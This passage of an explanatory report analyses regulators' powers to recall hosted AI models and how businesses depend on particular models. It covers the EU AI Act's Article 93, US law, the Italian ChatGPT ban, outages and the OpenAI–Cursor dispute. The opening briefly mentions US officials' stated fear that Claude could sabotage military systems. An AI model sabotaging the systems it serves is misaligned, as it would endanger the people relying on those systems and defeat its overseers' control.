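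Six months matches OpenAI's standard notice period, so the phase-out was not unusually long. But it fits poorly with the government's argument, because officials who really feared sabotage would have had good reason to remove Claude from military systems first, and those systems kept it longest. The government chose the deadline during a political dispute, and nobody has published an engineering estimate to support it. The deadline is therefore better evidence of what officials thought they could tolerate than of how long the work required.

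A safety order would raise the same problem. Agencies that had built a model into their operations would ask for exemptions, and the authority would have to decide whether to let a model it considered dangerous keep running in the most sensitive places.

### The European Union's power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act contains a power written for this purpose. It covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies can build into their products. The European Commission supervises their developers through its AI Office and has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The Act sets out a series of steps:

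1. The Commission can ask a developer for documents and information under Article 91. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office to a model that it suspects of posing a concrete risk across the EU.

2. If the information is not enough, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers that come from the most capable models. The office can appoint outside experts and demand access through the API or by other means, including to source code.

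3. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to comply with its legal duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

4. Before any of these steps, the office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

The Act uses the word "request", but a developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the limit would be:

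€40 billion × 3% = €1.2 billion

The Commission must give reasons for a measure and normally allow the developer at least ten working days to respond first. In urgent cases the Commission can skip that wait, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and review the decision. The developer can challenge the measure in the EU's courts, but it stays in force in the meantime unless a judge suspends it. Anthropic had none of these assurances in June 2026.

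Under the Act, the Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Act does not expressly repeat that test for a recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". It defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, but does not say exactly what recalling a hosted model involves. A provider could probably comply with an order to withdraw a model from the EU market by refusing European users, and keep running the model elsewhere.

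None of the orders against ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok used Article 93. Its first use would show how long the steps take. If the Commission worked through information requests, an evaluation and a dialogue in turn, the process could take months, and many more businesses might depend on the model by then. If it used the urgent route, it would have to defend a decision made on much less evidence.

### What US law allows after release

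Congress has not given any federal agency a general power to recall an AI model. The closest powers apply only to particular industries or were written for other problems. The road safety regulator can order a carmaker to fix or recall a car with dangerous software, and the Food and Drug Administration can order the recall of a medical device. Either power might cover a model built into such a product, but neither agency could use its power to withdraw a general chatbot.

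The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In a 2021 settlement, it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. Such a settlement can go further than a shutdown because the company must delete the weights. But the commission must first show that the company broke the law, and a company may produce a dangerous model without deceiving anyone.

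Commerce has a separate power over technology from foreign adversaries. In 2024 it used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky and to stop updates to copies that Americans already had. It could try to use the power against a Chinese chatbot, but the power does not cover an American developer.

State laws on frontier models, the most capable ones, rely on disclosure. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not let officials respond to such a report by ordering the developer to withdraw a model.

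An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled and letting the attorney general ask a court to intervene. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours and penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The law takes effect in January 2027. In both states, officials may learn of a danger within days but have no specific power to remove the model that caused it. They could still go to court under general consumer protection law if they had evidence of a violation.

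### Whether governments should have the power

Anthropic's support for a statutory power to block or reverse unsafe deployments is more credible because the power would apply to its own models. But a company with a large safety staff might cope with strict tests better than a smaller rival.

Critics have good reason to worry that a government could abuse the power to remove a model. The threat of removal alone may be enough to influence a developer's politics or its chatbot's answers. Judge Lin concluded that officials had probably already used a security power to punish criticism. Independent evaluators and quick access to a judge would reduce the danger, but a developer could still lose many customers before it won its case.

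Officials can also be wrong. They may know less about a model than its developer does, and they are likely to get more blame for failing to stop a disaster than for needlessly removing a useful service. Even a correct decision may do little if dangerous users can switch to another model.

Governments without a recall power have still acted against deployed models, using laws designed for other purposes, which weakens these objections. Italy used privacy law, and the United States used procurement law and then export controls. Under such laws, people end up arguing about the wrong question. Courts in the Italian case considered which country's regulator was in charge, and lawyers in the American one debated whether using a chatbot counts as an export. Neither dispute required anyone to establish how dangerous the model was.

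A dedicated law would need to state what evidence justifies removal, who reviews it, how long an emergency order can last, and what the developer must do to restore the model. It would also need to cover partner clouds and fine-tuned versions. Article 93 and the provisions around it cover some of these points. The orders against ChatGPT, Grok and Fable 5 specified few of them in advance, and each order ended within about a month, after the developer had promised changes. Governments have shown that they can interrupt a hosted model quickly, but they have much less experience of keeping one offline when its developer refuses to compromise and has the time and money to fight in court.

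## How much businesses depend on a particular hosted model

A government that ordered a developer to withdraw a model would need to know how much ordinary business would stop. Adoption figures don't measure this, because they count the firms that use AI. A law firm whose staff use Claude all day may lose an hour if one version disappears and they can pick another, while a warehouse that uses a model for one small task may stop working if nobody has written a fallback. Dependence is what a business loses when a particular model is withdrawn, and the best evidence about it comes from occasions when access ended without warning.

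### Italian programmers without ChatGPT

Italy's privacy order of March 2023 created one of these occasions, because programmers in Italy lost ChatGPT overnight while those in neighbouring countries kept it. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and publish code. According to *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024), they compared the Italians with users in France and Austria. Their method, difference in differences, takes the change in the Italians' output after the ban and subtracts the other group's change over the same days, which cancels out anything that affected both groups equally.

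The Italians' output, measured by the software releases they published, fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians searched more for ways around the ban and made more use of Tor, which hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that people quickly found ways back to ChatGPT but lost working time while they looked.

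The fall by half is hard to interpret because programmers publish releases only occasionally, and a release put off from Monday to Wednesday looks the same in the figures as two days of lost work. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same researchers, covered more than 36,000 users and found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did less on routine tasks. GitHub Copilot, which also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout, so many programmers still had a substitute designed for their work.

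*Beyond Code* (2025) studied the same ban but counted activity by the week, compared Italy with France and Portugal, and continued until after ChatGPT returned. It estimated the benefit of having ChatGPT at about 6% of programmers' output. Weekly counts smooth out short postponements, so this estimate is probably a better guide than the two-day fall to what Italian programmers lost over the month.

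These studies cover a time when ChatGPT was four months old and most people used it by typing questions into a chat window. Some Italian developers complained online that they had lost an essential part of their daily routine, but few companies had yet built products that would fail without ChatGPT.

### Outages in 2025 and 2026

Qiang Cheng and colleagues found that trading in US shares fell during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that some investors were using the chatbot to digest news, but that study also dates from the time of older models. Wenbin Wu's *AIDA* (2026) provides newer evidence on service failures, with a registry of 5,868 incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 at 30 companies that provide AI or the infrastructure around it. In that time, Anthropic's services for developers had 303 disruptions that lasted between an hour and a day, and OpenAI's had 175.

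Wu compared these dates with activity on Ethereum, a blockchain where traders run programs that profit from price differences and from the order of other people's trades. The blockchain publicly records when someone launches a new trading program and when existing programs trade, so Wu could separate building software from running it.

An eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic cut the number of accounts that released a new trading program to about two-thirds of the usual level on the same day. The number was down by a similar amount two days later, probably because the outage had interrupted programs at an earlier stage of writing. Three days after the outage it seemed to rise above normal, though this could be chance. Over the four days, the total was about 15% lower than it would have been without the outage, with a margin of error from almost nothing to 31%.

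Trading programs already in service kept running during outages. Arbitrage, which exploits price differences between markets, continued at 99% of its usual rate. A trading program must act within thousandths of a second, and a hosted model takes several seconds to answer, so traders can't consult one during a live trade. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral did fall sharply during outages, but these sales come in bursts when prices move, so Wu leaves the cause open.

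The blockchain doesn't show which traders used AI or who switched to another provider when theirs failed. But the same people released other kinds of program at close to the usual rate, which makes it less likely that they were working less overall on those days.

The result suggests that a business's losses depend heavily on where it uses the model. A software company that writes code with Claude and an insurer that summarises incoming claims letters with a model would both count as adopters in a survey. If their models were withdrawn, the software company could still sell the code it had already finished, but the insurer would immediately stop getting summaries.

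Staff may also keep some of their gains after losing access to a model. Wu cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support workers. After several months of using an AI assistant, these workers kept their faster pace during outages, apparently because they had learned better ways of answering customers.

Outages are imperfect evidence of how a withdrawal would affect businesses. A trader who expects the service back by evening can wait, but a customer whose model is permanently withdrawn has to find another. Outages also tend to take down several of a provider's models at once, so they are better evidence about losing a provider for a few hours than about losing one model.

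### What changes along with the model's name

TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a guide for system administrators, advises that most code needs only a new model name, but it lists exceptions. GPT-5 let customers set its reasoning effort to "minimal", which the smaller replacements don't offer. They accept "none" instead, but GPT-6.2 Sol, the replacement for GPT-5 itself, rejects "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI recommends in place of GPT-5 mini, can use outside tools only through OpenAI's newer interface.

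A wrong setting usually produces an error message, so programmers find it quickly, but changes in a model's answers are harder to spot. Companies adjust their prompts over months until one model reliably does what they want, and another model may respond differently to the same prompts.

For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave 50 programming problems to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and tested whether the answers would run exactly as written. The share that ran fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person would have ignored the marks, but a program that ran the answer directly would have failed. Both models have long been retired, but any software that reads a model's output automatically is still vulnerable to such changes.

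To find such faults before its customers do, a company needs a test suite, a collection of typical requests with known good answers. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI scheduled its own testing dashboard, Evals, to close on 30 November 2026, 11 days before the planned retirement of GPT-5. Companies that kept their tests there therefore had to replace the testing tool and the model at about the same time.

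The recommended replacement can also change. By the start of December, with about ten days left, OpenAI had changed its recommendation for replacing GPT-5 again, to GPT-6.2 Sol.

Businesses in regulated industries have more work to do when a model is replaced. A bank that has documented how its lending software behaves may have to document it again for the new model, even if that model gives better answers. Speed can matter too, since a model that is more accurate but takes twice as long to respond may be too slow for phone calls.

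### One migration with invented numbers

Suppose that a company sorts guests' emails for hotels. Each month it sends a million emails to GPT-5 mini, which labels each one and drafts a short reply. An average email takes 1,500 tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) and the answer takes 200. The company, its workload and its hours are invented, but the prices are the ones that TecAdmin took from OpenAI's price list on 1 December 2026. The company's monthly bill for GPT-5 mini is:

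1,500 million × $0.25 per million + 200 million × $2 per million = $775

If the new model used as many tokens as the old one, the bill would be $2,500 with GPT-6.1 Terra, the replacement OpenAI recommends, or $250 with GPT-6 Luna. The company decides to try Luna.

| Task | Hours (invented) |
|---|---:|
| Find every program that calls the old model | 6 |
| Change the name and settings | 10 |
| Run 2,000 old emails through the new model and check the answers | 40 |
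| Rewrite the prompts and repeat the tests | 30 |
| Repair the software that reads the answers | 8 |
| Try the new model on a tenth of the live emails | 16 |
| **Total** | **110** |

At $90 an hour, the 110 hours of work cost $9,900. Luna saves $525 a month, so the migration pays for itself after about 19 months. The median lifetime of the twelve retired models compared earlier was 16 months, so the company may have to migrate again before it breaks even. With six months' notice, though, the work averages less than an hour per working day.

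Now suppose GPT-5 mini disappears on a Friday evening. By Saturday night, an engineer has changed the model name and settings, and Luna is answering emails without having been tested. In its first trial, Luna puts 4% of emails in the wrong category, compared with 1.5% for the old model. On 33,000 emails a day, that adds about 800 mistakes. Three engineers need most of a working week to finish the tests and rewrite the prompts, and by then roughly 4,000 more emails than usual have been misclassified.

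The hotels would be annoyed, but the company would survive. If the company sorted patients' messages instead, it might have to switch the system off until the tests were done. At 20 seconds a message, sorting them by hand would then add 185 hours of staff work a day. The harm from a sudden withdrawal therefore depends less on the number of requests than on whether the business can tolerate an untested model for a week.

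A company can prepare for part of this with little work by keeping each model's name in a single configuration value, as TecAdmin advises, so that programmers don't have to search for it. It can also test a second model in advance and repeat the test periodically, which would cut the hotel company's week of disruption to minutes. But it would have to pay for that testing every year to guard against something that might never happen.

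### Many models, few changes of provider

Two investors have published the most detailed surveys of how companies choose between models, and both have an interest in the results. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers for *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*. Of these, 37% said their companies used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. The firm has many AI investments, including the maker of the coding tool Cursor, so it benefits if businesses believe they should buy from many AI companies.

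Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* found that, over the previous year, 66% of the companies surveyed had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, 23% had made no change and only 11% had moved to another provider. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, so it benefits if Anthropic's customers look loyal.

The two results are consistent. Companies often replace models but seldom leave a supplier, and a company that uses five models can't necessarily substitute one for another. It may use one to write code and another to answer customers, and have tested neither for the other's job. Andreessen Horowitz also reported that switching was getting harder as companies built agents, which carry out many steps in a row. Each step has its own instructions and checks, and a small difference in an early step can spoil the later ones.

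Both surveys date from 2025 and rely on what managers told investors. Nobody seems to have published a count of companies that have tried running on their fallback for a day.

### OpenAI's plan to leave Cursor

Cursor, a code editor that lets programmers choose between models from several developers, was a large OpenAI customer. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

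OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It also cited its upcoming model, Astra, as a reason for stricter control over who used its technology. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, but said it would supply no new models in the meantime.

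Cursor's co-founder, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026). Some reports, including Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), gave this as 5% of customers. The share of customers could be much higher, because many might use an OpenAI model only once a week, for a problem that other models can't solve. Truell also had a reason to make the loss sound small. Even so, Cursor had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years and offered its models to everyone, so a share anywhere near 5% shows that a business can adopt a provider's models widely without depending on them heavily.

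Users could continue by connecting their own OpenAI accounts, installing OpenAI's coding agent Codex inside the editor, or choosing another model. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) noted that a user's own account would work for chat and supervised agents, but not for autocomplete, cloud agents or scheduled automations. Programmers who had delegated most of their work to the software would therefore have had to use another developer's model for those features. Engadget reported that Anthropic promised to keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor.

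When 12 November came, OpenAI left access in place and set no new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tool would offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the deal added protections around the use of its models and their output, but the companies published neither the details nor the price.

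The cut-off therefore never happened, and nobody can measure the harm it would have done. If OpenAI kept to its August announcement, the actual loss was that Cursor's subscribers couldn't use Astra through the editor's own service for about three months after its release.

OpenAI didn't explain its change of mind. Clubic repeated guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX wanted to protect an expensive purchase. SpaceX may also hope to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it already does to Anthropic. If any of this is right, the supplier depended on the customer too, and a developer's need for revenue can push it to restore access, as can pressure from users.

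As with the postponed retirements, customers who spent the autumn preparing did so for nothing, while those who ignored the deadline lost little.

### Losing one model and losing a provider

When a single model is withdrawn, the customer keeps the same account, contract and interface, and usually moves to an older or newer model from the same developer. A customer who loses access to the whole provider loses these obvious substitutes too.

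| What the customer relies on | If one model goes | If the provider goes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tests | Programmers adjust them | Programmers adjust them, probably more heavily |
| Fine-tuned versions | Those based on that model stop | All of them stop |
| Interface and tools | Mostly unchanged | Programmers rewrite the connections |
| Stored files and agents | Usually stay | Lost unless the customer has copies |
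| Contract, privacy and security approval | Usually still valid | Start again, unless another supplier already has approval |
| Nearest substitute | The same developer's other models | A rival's model |

For the hotel company, losing GPT-5 mini meant 110 hours of work. If it lost OpenAI altogether, it would also have to sign a contract with a new supplier and might need each hotel's consent to send it guests' emails. Its engineers couldn't speed up either step, and a hotel chain's lawyers might take a month.

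Government action has caused both kinds of loss, that of a model and that of a provider. The US Commerce Department's June 2026 order removed two models, while the Trump administration's decision to stop buying Claude removed a provider. Italy's ban was an intermediate case because it closed ChatGPT but left OpenAI's API open.

A business that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock can switch to another developer's model under the same contract and with the same security controls. This makes the business less dependent on Anthropic but more dependent on Amazon.

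### How far a fallback protects a business

Many companies put a gateway between their software and the developers they buy from. If a request to one model fails, the gateway sends it to another. Software like this supports the view that any single model is replaceable, and Wu's registry allows a rough estimate of how much it could help. Between 1 January 2025 and 28 October 2026, a period of 15,984 hours, the longer disruptions to developers' services added up to 838 hours at Anthropic and 887 hours at OpenAI. If the two companies' failures were unrelated, and no two incidents at the same company overlapped, both would have been in trouble at once for about:

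838 × 887 ÷ 15,984 ≈ 47 hours

A customer with a working gateway would have faced about two hours of trouble a month instead of nearly 40. That overstates the benefit of a fallback, because failures at different companies can share a cause. Among disruptions to model developers' services with a stated cause, 27% came from a cloud company that the developer relied on, but only about one report in 20 gave a cause, so the true share could be quite different. The calculation also assumes that the second model does the job as well as the first, which only testing can establish.

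The opposing view is that agents and shared suppliers are making sudden removal more disruptive. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that coding tools were moving towards tighter integration between models and "harnesses", the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. IDC sells market research to technology companies and wrote this before OpenAI reversed its decision. The reversal makes the withdrawal a weaker example, but the argument still stands because a developer that sells both the model and the harness has little reason to make either work well with a rival's product.

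The evidence suggests that businesses can usually replace a single model. Italian programmers recovered within days, Ethereum traders postponed more work than they abandoned, and companies routinely change models when a developer retires one. The exceptions are businesses that can't use an untested model even briefly, and those whose fine-tuned version exists nowhere else. There is less evidence about losing a provider, and it is more worrying. The longest unplanned losses that researchers have measured are the four weeks in Italy, when ChatGPT was new, and outages of up to a day.

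All of these customers could also count on another provider having enough capacity for them. During an ordinary outage, only some of a provider's customers move to a rival, and they soon move back. If a government order removed a leading provider for weeks, all its customers would need another one on the same day. The rivals might not have enough servers, since excess demand caused 19% of the disruptions with a stated cause in Wu's registry. A gateway that had passed every test could then send its requests to a service too overloaded to respond.
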